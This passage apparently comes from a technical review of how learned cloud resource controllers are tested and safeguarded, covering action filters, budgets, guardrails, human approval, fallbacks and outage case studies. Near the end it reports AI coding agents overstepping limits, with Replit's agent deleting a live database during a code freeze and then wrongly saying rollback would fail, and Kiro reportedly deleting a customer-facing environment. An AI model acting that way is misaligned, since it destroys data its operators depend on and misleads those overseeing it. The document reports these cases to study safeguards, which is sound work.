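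Even so, MaRCA is hard to reconcile with the claim by Khilji and colleagues that production systems do not use reinforcement learning for orchestration at scale. It allocates a scarce computing resource at a very large scale, and it learned to do so by reinforcement learning. The claim is easier to defend if it is limited to starting servers, placing jobs on machines and moving services, none of which MaRCA does. MaRCA decides how much work to do on requests that have already arrived. A poor decision results in one slightly worse advertisement, and the next request gets a fresh decision. The risk is therefore closer to that of routing than of placement, and MaRCA is unusually easy to test with an ordinary A/B test. Its success is a good reason to try reinforcement learning on decisions of this kind, but weak evidence that a learned scheduler would be safe.

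### Why Google chose a readable rule

Google's Borg software places jobs on machines across the company's data centers. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept more jobs, so any idle processors on it are stranded. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes how Google looked for a better placement rule with a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and an automatic test scores each version.

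The resulting rule is a few lines long. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the highest score wins. A job that would take half of both gets a score of −3. One that would take 20% of the free processor capacity and 80% of the free memory gets −5.25, because it would leave a machine with plenty of processors and little memory. The last two terms penalize this imbalance.

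The team developed the rule in a simulator built on past snapshots of Google's workloads, then tested it on recent workloads not used in the search. It outperformed the rule in production, so Google deployed it across all of its data centers. Later measurements agreed with the simulator, and the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources that would otherwise be stranded. Because this was a comparison over time rather than a randomized trial, much of the evidence for the gain comes from the agreement between the simulator and the later measurements.

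Google preferred this rule to deep reinforcement learning partly because it performed better, and partly because engineers can read it, find faults in it, predict what it will do and deploy it easily. These four properties make testing easier, whereas a neural policy would need the searches and solvers of the previous section. A learned scheduler would have to save noticeably more than the rule to justify that extra work. There may not be much more to save where a single formula captures most of the problem, as it seems to here.

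### Trials that stay private

Companies seldom publish trials that fail. A company gains little by announcing that its new controller caused slow responses or saved nothing, and its engineers usually have other work to do. The published record therefore makes learned controllers look better than they are, even if every paper in it is honest.

Chance alone can produce some of the successes. Suppose 20 companies each test a candidate that is exactly as good as the incumbent, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm. Half of the false alarms favor the candidate, so each trial has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement. The chance that at least one of the 20 trials shows one is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. If only that company publishes a paper, readers see a convincing success without knowing about the other 19 trials.

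This is less of a worry for MaRCA, whose effect is many times its margin of error. Even so, JD.com's result may be public because it was positive, and a similar system that gained nothing elsewhere may have gone unreported. Puffer is valuable partly because it is an exception. Yan and colleagues reported that sophisticated controllers failed to beat a simple one, accounted for the streams they had excluded, and released their data every week so that others could check the analysis.

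## Limits and fallbacks after the switch

A policy that passed every test can still fail later, because the tests covered the traffic, software and machines of the time. Qiu, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *AWARE*, measured how much a trained policy suffers from such changes. They trained a learned autoscaler called FIRM on a five-node Kubernetes cluster until it stopped improving, then changed its task:

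| Change | Average drop in reward | Retraining needed |
|---|---|---|
| A different application | 45.6% | About 230 episodes |
| Larger files | 12.8% | About 70 episodes |
| From busy to quiet traffic | 19.9% | About 98 episodes |
| From quiet to busy traffic | 21.8% | About 107 episodes |

An episode is 100 decisions, so with a 15-second step, 107 episodes take almost two days. The service has to keep working during that time. Some safeguards therefore limit what the learned controller can do at any time, and others take control away from it when they detect a problem.

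### Filters on single actions

*Safe-operation-constrained reinforcement-learning-based application manager* (Nag, Burk and colleagues, 2020) describes a VMware design that puts filters between the policy and the system. A filter can pass, change or drop an action. In the paper's example, a command splits a server's disk into two partitions. The operating system accepts any size from zero to the whole disk, but engineers may have found that very small partitions can lead to crashes. If the smallest safe share is 10% and the policy outputs 3%, the filter changes it to 10%.

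The same action can be very useful in one state and cause data loss in another, so removing it altogether would be simpler but would also lose its benefits. An operator also can't find every bad combination of action and state by testing. A system with 1,000 actions and 10,000 states has ten million combinations, and trying each once for 15 seconds would take almost five years.

When a filter changes an action, the traces used for the next round of training need to record the action that the system carried out. If they record the 3% that the policy requested instead, a learner such as VMware's twin will wrongly learn that 3% partitions work well.

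A series of individually acceptable actions can also cause harm. If a filter limits an autoscaler to removing two copies per 15-second step, the autoscaler can still go from 20 copies to two in nine steps, or two minutes and 15 seconds.

### Budgets on change

An action budget limits the total change over a period. Vilcu and colleagues include action budgets in VMware's later design, and Ding and Wang (2026) give concrete numbers for one in *HELIOS*. HELIOS places services on machines from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A language model writes candidate policies in advance as short programs, and a simulator picks the best, so the policy does not come from reinforcement learning. But the safeguards around it, which Ding and Wang call guardrails, would work the same way for a neural network.

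With 200 services, at most ten may move in each five-minute step, and a service that has moved must stay where it is for half an hour. The ten-move limit applies only to running services, so when a whole cloud fails, restarting its services elsewhere does not count toward the limit.

Such a budget slows a bad policy but does not stop it, since all 200 services could still move within 100 minutes. One candidate made 2,052 moves in two simulated days, well below the 5,760 allowed, and its services were down or short of capacity 61% of the time. The moves can explain only about five percentage points of that, because each one interrupts a service for no more than about 15 minutes. Most of the harm must have had another cause, such as overloaded machines, which a budget on moves does not limit.

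*SmartOClock* (2024), a Microsoft system, runs processors above their normal speed when that helps a service. It divides the available power into budgets based on each server's predicted need, and each server enforces its own budget. In simulations based on production traces, servers using it had to cut their power use up to 95% less often.

### A guarantee for any policy

The guardrails in HELIOS also keep premium services off spot machines, which cost much less than normal ones but which the cloud provider can take back at any time. Ding and Wang prove that the following holds in every step, even if the policy is hostile or crashes:

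- No premium service goes onto a spot machine.
- At most 5% of the services move.
- Every service goes to a machine with enough unreserved capacity for it.
- The control loop completes the step.

The proof is short because it covers only the guardrails, not the policy's internals. For a premium service, for example, the software removes all spot machines from the options before the policy ranks them, so the policy cannot select one. The guarantee therefore still holds after the policy is retrained, whereas a solver's proof about a neural network applies to only one set of weights.

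The last property also requires the guardrails to have a time limit, which the published argument does not include. The software catches errors in the policy, but a policy stuck in an endless loop raises no error.

The guarantee does not cover cost or service quality. The candidate with 61% violations satisfied it, as did another with 29%. In the main test, Ding and Wang ran seven controllers behind the same guardrails, and the three-day cost ranged from $665 to $1,575.

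They also simulated what happens when providers take back spot machines more often than usual:

| Interruptions | Cost with guardrails | Premium violations with guardrails | Cost without | Premium violations without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $731 | 0.17% | $219 | 0.18% |
| 4 times normal | $691 | 0.17% | $146 | 0.16% |
| 10 times normal | $1,412 | 0.17% | $825 | 97.68% |

In the first two rows, removing the guardrails cuts costs by 70% or more and hardly changes the service, so an operator who judged them by an ordinary month would probably switch them off. In the last row, premium services without guardrails are unavailable almost all the time.

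### Lookahead

A controller can also predict the results of an action before taking it. The controller in VMware's later design uses its prediction networks to explore a tree of possible action sequences, according to the patent examiner's account of the claims by Vilcu and colleagues.

Suppose four copies of a service are running at 60% processor load, and demand is growing by 10% per step. Removing one copy raises the load to an acceptable 80% at first, but it reaches 97% two steps later. A controller that rejects any action predicted to push the load above 90% within two steps would keep the fourth copy.

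The check depends on the network's prediction, so if the network predicts flat demand, its forecast stays at 80% and the removal passes. A network trained on traces of normal operation tends to be least accurate in unusual conditions, when the check matters most. The controller also cannot search the whole tree, because an autoscaler with five actions has about 95 trillion possible sequences for the next five minutes.

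Filters can also use predictions. Nag and colleagues give the example of a filter that, when a predicted measurement is too high, repeatedly halves a value in the action until that value falls below a set maximum. The cooling platform DCVerse does something similar with its digital twin.

### Human approval

Nag, Yankov and colleagues (2020), in *Administrator-monitored Reinforcement-learning-based Application Manager*, describe a third VMware design, in which a person can veto actions:

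1. Filters pick out the actions that need approval.
2. The software sends the proposed action to one or more administrators and starts a timer.
3. If they accept, the action goes ahead. If they reject it, the policy offers another action or does nothing.
4. If nobody answers in time, a stored setting determines whether the action goes ahead.
5. If there is no such setting, the software computes a score from the policy's own preference for the action, how often administrators have accepted it before and how quickly they answered.

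An action can therefore go ahead without anyone reviewing it. The score reduces caution where it is most useful, since an action with a long record of approvals may be harmful in a state that no administrator has seen. For actions that are hard to undo, the safer setting is to do nothing when nobody answers.

Human approval suits slow, infrequent decisions such as moving a database. For an autoscaler with a 15-second step, sending even 1% of decisions to a person would produce about 58 requests a day. If the person takes ten minutes to answer, the answer is based on a state that is 40 steps old, so the software should at least run its filters again before carrying out an approved action.

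The US patent office granted Nag and colleagues this patent in February 2021 and the one on action filters in June. A patent does not require evidence that a design makes a system safer, so both are best read as descriptions of what engineers could build.

### SOL's separate model and actuator

Microsoft tested several safeguards by deliberately breaking learned controllers. In *SOL*, Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022) counted 77 kinds of agents (small control programs) on Azure servers and estimated that 35% of them could benefit from learning. These agents would learn on the server while customers use it, so nobody could test the finished model beforehand.

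SOL is a framework that splits each agent into a model and an actuator. The model collects data, learns, and makes predictions that each have an expiry time. The actuator changes the server's settings. The two run independently, so the actuator can still act when the model is slow or stuck.

One of the test agents, SmartOverclock, uses Q-learning to set processor speed once a second. It chooses between the normal 1.5 GHz and two higher speeds, which help some programs and only waste power for others. The team injected a different fault to test each check:

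| Check | Response | Injected fault | Effect without the check | Effect with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is each reading physically possible? | Discard the reading | 5% of readings invalid | 17% lower performance | No loss |
| Has a higher speed helped over the last ten seconds? | Return to normal speed, apart from occasional trials | Model always picks the top speed for a program limited by its disk | 268% more power | 18% more power |
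| Has a valid prediction arrived within five seconds? | Return to normal speed | Model stalls for 30 seconds just as the work ends | 36% more power | 3% more power |

A fourth check measures results directly, regardless of what the model predicts. For SmartOverclock, it measures how much useful work the processor has done over the last 100 seconds and returns the processor to normal speed if it has done too little.

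The check on results can act too late if it works alone. A second agent moves rarely used data to slower, cheaper memory and aims to keep at least 80% of memory accesses in fast memory. On a deliberately difficult workload, it met this target 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% with all of them. When its model went wrong for several rounds in a row, the check on results took several minutes to bring the agent back within its target. The check on the model prevented the violation by blocking the bad predictions.

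A check on results cannot detect a broken model while its choices happen to be right. The model that always picked the top speed performed well on a busy storage service, because that service always benefits from a higher speed. Its fault would have shown only when the workload changed. Wang and colleagues also chose the faults themselves and ran the tests on a single server. Their experiments show that each check catches the kind of fault it was built for, but not that the checks together would catch most faults in production.

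### Recognizing unfamiliar conditions

Other monitors try to recognize that a policy is out of its depth before it takes a bad action. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar compared three warning signals in *Online Safety Assurance for Learning-Augmented Systems* (2020), using a learned video-streaming controller that could hand over to a simple rule. Each signal responds to something different:

- The input looks unlike the training data.
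- Several separately trained policies prefer different actions.
- Several separately trained networks disagree about the future reward.

Suppose an autoscaler trained on up to 400 requests a second receives 500 during a product launch. The first signal raises an alarm even if the policy handles the load well. The second raises one if three policies would add one copy and two would add two, although either choice might be fine. The third doesn't raise one in that case, because the networks predict similar rewards, but it does when some of them predict a serious loss. The third signal seems closest to what an operator cares about.

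Agreement between networks is still weak evidence that they are right. If all of them trained in a simulator where new copies start instantly, they will all underestimate the danger of waiting. REGUARD's override rules are a more recent monitor, and a narrower one because they react only to states that resemble failures its search has already found.

### Switching too early or too late

A monitor also needs a rule for how long an alarm must last before the fallback takes over. The autoscaler reward from the first section has a penalty of 0.01 per copy and 1 per missed SLO in each 15-second step. If the learned controller normally runs two fewer copies than the incumbent, it avoids 0.02 in penalties per step, or 3,456 in a 30-day month. After a fallback, the incumbent stays in charge for at least an hour, or 240 steps, so an unnecessary fallback adds at least 240 × 0.02 = 4.8 in penalties.

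Suppose the monitor raises 100 false alarms a month. Ten last at least a minute, one lasts at least five minutes, and none lasts an hour. The learned controller also actually fails five times a month, and each time it misses its SLO in every step until the fallback takes over.

| Wait before switching | Unnecessary switches | Savings lost | Missed SLOs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 100 | 480 | 5 | 485 |
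| 1 minute | 10 | 48 | 20 | 68 |
| 5 minutes | 1 | 4.8 | 100 | 104.8 |
| 1 hour | 0 | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

Waiting a minute before switching to the fallback costs the least here. Switching after 15 seconds loses 14% of the monthly savings to false alarms, while waiting an hour loses 35% to real failures. If each missed SLO cost 100 times as much, switching after 15 seconds would be best. Without a fallback, a single failure that lasted a weekend would cost more than three months of savings.

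Wang and colleagues set shorter time limits where a late prediction does more harm. SmartOverclock waits five seconds for a late prediction, because the delay wastes only a little power. Another SOL agent, which lends a customer's idle processor cores to other work, waits a tenth of a second before giving them back. In one test, an agent that kept waiting during a one-second delay made the customer's slowest responses up to 30% slower.

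### AWARE's cover for a learner in training

The fallback can also run the service until the learned controller is ready. Qiu and colleagues found that FIRM needed about 400 episodes of training on the live system to catch up with the standard Kubernetes autoscalers. FIRM violated SLOs 56 times as often as the autoscalers in the first 100 episodes and ten times as often in the last 100. The autoscalers had five violations per 100 episodes, so over the 400 episodes they had about 20 and FIRM had roughly 500.

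Their framework, AWARE, puts the standard autoscalers in charge first:

1. The standard autoscalers run the service while the learner trains on their traces.
2. When the learner's average reward reaches a threshold, it takes control and continues to train.
3. When its reward is both high and steady, AWARE stops the training and keeps the policy fixed.
4. If the reward later drops or starts to fluctuate, training resumes.

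This protection reduced SLO violations during training by a factor of 16.9. If that factor applies to all 400 episodes, about 30 violations remained, not far above the 20 under the standard autoscalers. Processor use was 47.5% higher and memory use 39.2% higher than with unprotected training.

The first handover is hard to get right because the learner has not yet acted, so its reward has to be estimated from another controller's traces. The fourth step is riskier. By default, a policy that has started to fail stays in control and experiments on the live service. Operators of critical services can choose to bring back the standard autoscalers during retraining, and this should probably be the default. AWARE also checks the reward only at the end of an episode, so with a 15-second step, a failure could last 25 minutes before AWARE responds.

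### What the incumbent inherits

A fallback's record of running the system safely comes from states that its own decisions produced, yet that record is usually why people consider it safe. Suppose a service receives 800 requests a second and each copy can complete 100. The Kubernetes formula with a 70% target would keep 12 copies, but a faulty learned controller has left only four, so requests are already piling up when the formula takes over.

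Measured processor use cannot exceed 100%, so the formula underestimates the shortage. It raises the number of copies from four to six (4 × 100 ÷ 70, rounded up), then to nine, then to 13. If new copies take 30 seconds to start, the queue grows to 18,000 requests and takes about two minutes to clear. The formula recovers, but customers have an outage they would not have had if it had stayed in charge.

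Let R be the set of states from which the incumbent can keep the system within its hard limits. The fallback works only if the system is still in R when the incumbent takes over. The learned controller should therefore be allowed to take an action only if every state that could plausibly follow before the handover is in R. In the example, suppose demand can rise by at most 10% in the time it takes to detect a fault and start new copies. Keeping at least nine copies when demand is 800 requests a second would then prevent the queue from growing. The requirement becomes a limit on actions that a simple filter can enforce.

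An operator can reset a processor's speed immediately, but some systems cannot be restored as quickly. When an operator stops SOL's memory agent, a clean-up program moves data back to fast memory until that memory is full, and the rest stays where it is.

Returning to a preferred arrangement can do harm. One controller that Ding and Wang tested recalculates the best placement for all services whenever prices change. When Microsoft's normal prices rose by 30%, the controller moved 95 services, and the violation rate for premium services rose from 0.137% to 0.336%. An incumbent scheduler could cause similar disruption if it took over a cluster that a learned scheduler had arranged very differently.

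The original controller's stored state can also be out of date when it takes back control. If PID cooling control keeps running in the background while a learned controller holds the room one degree warmer, it accumulates temperature error for hours and may switch to full cooling as soon as it takes over. Engineers can avoid this by resetting the accumulated error at the handover. The Kubernetes autoscaler has a similar problem if it was switched off, because it has no history for its five-minute look-back.

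Operators can test the fallback by handing control back to the incumbent controller at random times during a canary release and recording how long it takes to settle. A switchback trial produces the same evidence without extra tests, because it already alternates between the two controllers. In the chiller trials by Luo and colleagues, the team discarded the first two hours of data after each handover, but those hours would be the most useful for judging the fallback.

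### Giving learning less authority

The incumbent controller can also stay in charge while a learned policy adjusts a few of its settings. *GenAI for Systems* (Tschand, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 275 papers, reports a shift toward such hybrids in chip layout, where learning guides classical optimization methods without replacing them. It also concludes that adoption depends more on whether a system can be verified than on how capable its model is.

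In the cloud scheduler that Asenov and colleagues tuned, learning changes only the weights of the eight scores, not the filter that runs before them, so even absurd weights cannot put a job on a machine without enough memory. Bad weights could still crowd jobs onto a few busy machines. The operator can undo the change by restoring the old weights, but jobs already in the wrong place stay there until they finish or move.

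In simulation, the method had less authority but still outperformed the best of the other tuning methods by 12%. It was trained on clusters of 30 to 180 machines and tested on clusters of 200 to 400.

But the way it searches for good weights would be a problem on a live cluster. The policy tries several sets of weights in a row, and its reward is

(best result among the trials − result with the default weights) ÷ result with the default weights.

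If the default weights score 100 and three trials score 40, 70 and 130, the reward is 30%. The two bad trials don't lower the reward, but on a live cluster both would have affected customers. The search should therefore run in a simulator or on spare machines, and only the final weights should go to the live scheduler.

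## Reports of failures in production

A web search in December 2026 found no public incident report attributing an outage to a reinforcement-learning resource controller. Such controllers may be safe, but there are more ordinary explanations for the lack of reports. The closest available evidence comes from failures of automatic controllers that follow fixed rules and of language-model agents that change production systems.

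### Why silence is weak evidence

Few learned resource controllers are known to be running in production. Khilji and colleagues found none used at scale for orchestration, with MaRCA as the clearest exception.

Companies also choose which failures to describe in public. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publicly lists summaries of major incidents, with seven entries from August 2019 to October 2025. A published report may mention only "automation" or "an autoscaler", without specifying whether the policy was learned. A controller that only wastes servers causes no incident to report.

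An operator learns little about how safe learned controllers are from the absence of public failure reports. Suppose ten companies each run a learned controller for a year. Each has a 10% chance of a serious outage, and one outage in five leads to a public report that names the controller. The chance of seeing no reports is (1 − 0.1 × 0.2)¹⁰, or 82%. If each company had a 50% chance of an outage instead, the chance of seeing no reports would still be 35%.

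### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into network addresses. Late on October 19, 2025, automation in AWS's Northern Virginia region removed every address from DynamoDB's main DNS record there, so programs could not open new connections to it through that name. The automation followed fixed rules, so the outage is not evidence about the quality of learned policies, but it does show how a control system can fail even when each part follows its instructions.

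AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two parts of the system. A program called the Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers each DNS record should point to and their share of the traffic. Three programs called Enactors, which run independently in separate locations, put the plans into effect. In the following sequence, the plan numbers are invented:

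1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the plan in force. It is, so A starts to apply it, but runs into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile writes many newer plans.
3. Enactor B quickly applies plan 150 to all the records.
4. B starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 150.
5. A finally reaches DynamoDB's main record and overwrites plan 150 with plan 100.
6. B's clean-up deletes plan 100, and all the addresses in the record disappear with it.
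7. Because the active plan no longer exists, no Enactor can apply another one.

A's check was correct in step 1, but it ran only once, and its result was out of date by step 5. Each update was also a transaction, which prevents two Enactors from mixing their changes to a record but doesn't prevent an old plan from being applied last. The clean-up selected plans by age, apparently without checking whether one was in use. The spare Enactors didn't help, because the fault required two of them to be working.

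Engineers had to repair the record by hand, and other systems took much longer to recover:

| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM | DynamoDB's addresses disappear |
| 12:38 AM | Engineers trace the outage to DNS |
| 1:15 AM | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair tools needed for the recovery |
| 2:25 AM | Engineers finish restoring the records, and customers reconnect over the next 15 minutes |
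| 4:14 AM | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the overloaded software that manages AWS's physical servers |
| 9:36 AM | Engineers switch off automatic failover for network load balancers |
| 1:50 PM | New virtual machines launch normally again |
| 2:09 PM | Engineers switch automatic failover back on |

The server-management software holds a lease on each physical server and needs DynamoDB to renew it, so leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that they timed out before it could finish, which added more work to its queue. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this situation. The software could maintain leases but could not recover once too many had expired, and a fallback controller can have the same weakness.

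Later, health checks failed on new virtual machines whose network settings had not yet arrived. In response, automatic failover took working capacity out of service, so switching off failover solved the problem.

Shadow mode would have missed the original fault, because one plan can overwrite another only if the writes are real. A canary release would have caught it only if the rare delay had happened during the trial. The most suitable test is an exhaustive search over the order of events. In a simplified model, Enactor A takes two steps (check and write) and Enactor B takes three (check, write and clean up). These steps can interleave in ten ways. In two of them, A checks before B writes, then writes between B's write and its clean-up, as happened in October. A program that tries every order would find this immediately, although the real system has many more steps to search.

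When an operator pairs a learned controller with a fallback, both programs can write to the same setting. A delayed command from the learned controller could arrive after the fallback has taken over and undo the fallback's changes. To prevent this, the system can number each handover and check each command's number just before applying it, rejecting any that are out of date.

AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also planned to test the server software's recovery and to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove during a failover. That limit is an action budget for a rule-based controller.

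### An autoscaler that made its own overload worse

Buildkite, a company that runs build and test jobs for software developers, had two outages involving autoscalers within 15 days in 2026. Nothing in either account suggests that the autoscalers used machine learning. They responded to current measurements, as the Kubernetes formula does.

Buildkite (2026) published a postmortem of the outage on September 9. Several of its services share a group of Redis servers (in-memory data stores), each of which accepts at most 65,000 connections. Buildkite had just moved an important service to Kubernetes, where it ran as more, smaller copies. Each copy opens its own connections, and the Redis servers were already using 60–80% of their connection capacity.

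At 18:43:10 UTC, connections to one Redis server began to time out. Programs tried to reconnect, which pushed the server to its connection limit, and requests slowed down. Twenty seconds later the autoscaler began starting more copies of the service, and within a minute it had doubled the number running. The new copies opened more connections, several Redis servers reached their limits, requests slowed further, and the autoscaler added more copies. It stopped at the maximum, about five times the original number.

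Up to 11.2% of requests to the affected service failed. At 20:02, a routine software deployment temporarily added copies and set off the same loop. This time the error rate reached 24.7%, and jobs waited up to ten minutes.

In a hypothetical case where connections are at 70% of the limit and the growing service holds half of them, doubling the service's copies would bring the total to 105%.

The autoscaler acted as if adding copies always makes requests faster. It does when processors are the bottleneck, but may not when the bottleneck is a shared database. A learned autoscaler could easily learn the same behavior. In the RLScale-Bench simulator, for example, response time depends only on the number of requests per copy, so adding a copy always helps. The monotonicity test that VMware's researchers used would not reveal the problem, because it gives a high score to an autoscaler that steadily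 adds copies as load rises.

Buildkite had shifted traffic in stages since late July, finishing only days before the outage, but this didn't expose the fault in time. The total number of connections grew with every stage, so the early stages were a poor guide to the last one. A simulator that included the connection limit or a worst-case search that could slow down Redis could have exposed the loop. Buildkite had modeled the extra connections but said it had not allowed for them adequately.

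Afterwards, the company made the autoscaler slower to add copies, reduced the number of extra copies during deployments and added 33% more Redis capacity. It also moved the two largest parts of the service back to the old platform, which was still available as a fallback.

The earlier outage, on August 25, came from a delay in starting new copies of some background workers. Lorin Hochstein's blog post *Thoughts on the Buildkite Aug 25 incident* (2026) quotes and explains the company's account. A deployment filled the free space in the cluster, so the new copies had to wait for more machines. The autoscaler's measurements didn't improve during the wait, so it kept requesting copies. Kubernetes can count copies that are still starting as idle when it averages processor use, but a measure such as the number of waiting jobs stays high until the new copies start work.

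Buildkite had set a high maximum so that the workers wouldn't run short of capacity. When the machines arrived, the sudden increase in copies helped overload the cluster's fixed-size internal DNS service, and customers saw failures across the platform. The service recovered about half an hour after the deployment.

A simulator with realistic start-up delays would have shown the excess requests for copies, but exposing the weak DNS service would probably have required a test on real machines. Hochstein writes that the load tests he has seen usually send extra traffic to a system in a steady state, and that he has never seen one that suddenly scales up a single service. Such a test would also be useful for learned autoscalers, because a new policy may add copies faster than the controller it replaces ever did.

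### Language-model agents with production access

A language-model agent that manages software can write any command its permissions allow, usually in response to a task described in words, while the other controllers in this field choose from a short list of actions. Engineers therefore can't list the agent's possible actions in advance, and traces from one task may be little help in predicting what it will do on the next. Its failures do test the safeguards around automatic changes, but they are not evidence about reinforcement-learning resource controllers.

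In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nothing in production was supposed to change. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025), whose account draws largely on Lemkin's social media posts. The agent wrote that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data himself.

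Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to NDTV, he also promised a refund and a postmortem.

One explanation the agent gave was that it had panicked. This is poor evidence of what went wrong, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, and the same agent was wrong about the rollback. Incident databases can introduce further errors. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry with AI-generated text, refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data.

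A rehearsal on a copy of the database might have shown that the agent sometimes ignores a freeze. But the freeze evidently left the agent able to write to the live database. If the software had blocked such writes, as the HELIOS guardrails block forbidden placements, the agent could not have deleted the data.

Amazon disputes press accounts of another case. In February 2026, Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh of Reuters relayed a Financial Times report about a 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system used by customers, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

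Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It called the interruption brief, without giving a duration. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which lets customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers asked about it. Amazon also rejected as "entirely false" the claim that a second event had affected AWS. The Decoder reports a narrower statement, that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

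Both explanations of the December event can be true. Excessive permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent may still have chosen it. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but we don't know how often a person would. AWS never published its internal report, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, so outsiders have to weigh the accounts of anonymous sources against that of a company that, as GeekWire points out, sells such agents to customers.

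Shadow mode would have suited this case better than it suits an autoscaler, because an engineer can tell that a command to delete a working environment is dangerous just by reading it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which gives a second person a chance to catch such a command.

Some outages linked to AI don't involve an agent acting on production. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) connects outages in the United States in November 2026 to patches that IT teams were rushing out for security flaws found by AI. A count of "AI outages" would group these with the Replit deletion, although the patch outages call for different tests, most obviously a canary release of each patch.

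### Current limits on these agents

Microsoft uses language-model agents to repair routine failures in Azure's supercomputers for AI. QCon AI's *Supercomputers and AI Agents for Self-Remediation at Azure High Performance Computing* (2026), the abstract of a talk scheduled for mid-December, lists four safeguards. The names are brief, so the explanations here are partly interpretation:

- Closed action sets: the agent picks from a fixed list of repairs.
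- Evidence grounding: it must base a repair on data from the system.
- Graduated autonomy: it gets more authority as its record improves.
- Escalation asymmetry: handing a problem to a person is easier than acting alone.

The closed action set matters most for testing. If an agent can only restart a machine or take it out of service, for example, engineers can again filter each action, set a budget for it and compare the agent's choices with the incumbent's. Giving an agent autonomy in stages depends on how much evidence the operator requires. By the rule of three, 300 independent approvals in a row show only that fewer than about 1% of similar proposals are bad, and that rate may be far too high for a repair that erases data.

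NVIDIA (2026) describes agents that help engineers find faults in its own AI clusters. Each connection to the infrastructure offers a small set of approved tools, and the system records every action. A summary generated by one of NVIDIA's language models adds that the agents start by investigating with read-only access, have limited permissions and show their evidence for engineers to review before acting. An agent with only read access cannot delete a database, but it can still mislead an engineer who acts on its advice, as Replit's agent did about the rollback.

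NVIDIA's and Microsoft's accounts both describe designs, and neither gives the share of repairs or recommendations that turned out to be wrong.

A controller can also hand over to a person too late. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, treats an agent that responds to alarms as a kind of control system. He predicts an incident in which the agent can't solve the problem, makes it worse by trying, and involves people only afterwards. They would then have to understand both the original fault and the agent's changes, perhaps while the agent was still making more. Operators could rehearse this predicted incident on a test cluster by letting an agent attempt a repair that cannot work, then measuring how long engineers take to stop it and restore the service.

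Many companies may be unprepared for that. Palo Alto Networks, which sells cloud security products, surveyed 2,800 security executives and practitioners in ten countries. *Palo Alto Networks flags AI agents cloud security risks* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 99% of organizations used AI agents in software development pipelines. The main finding in *AI agents are joyriding through production environments* (Wagner, 2026) is that companies let agents change production systems but have little ability to trace or quickly stop the agents. *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 40% have difficulty tracing what agents did.

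The company profits if customers worry about these problems, and the survey measures what respondents say rather than how often agents cause harm. Even so, if the 40% is roughly right, many organizations would struggle to tell whether an agent had caused an outage, and such outages might never be publicly reported as agent failures.
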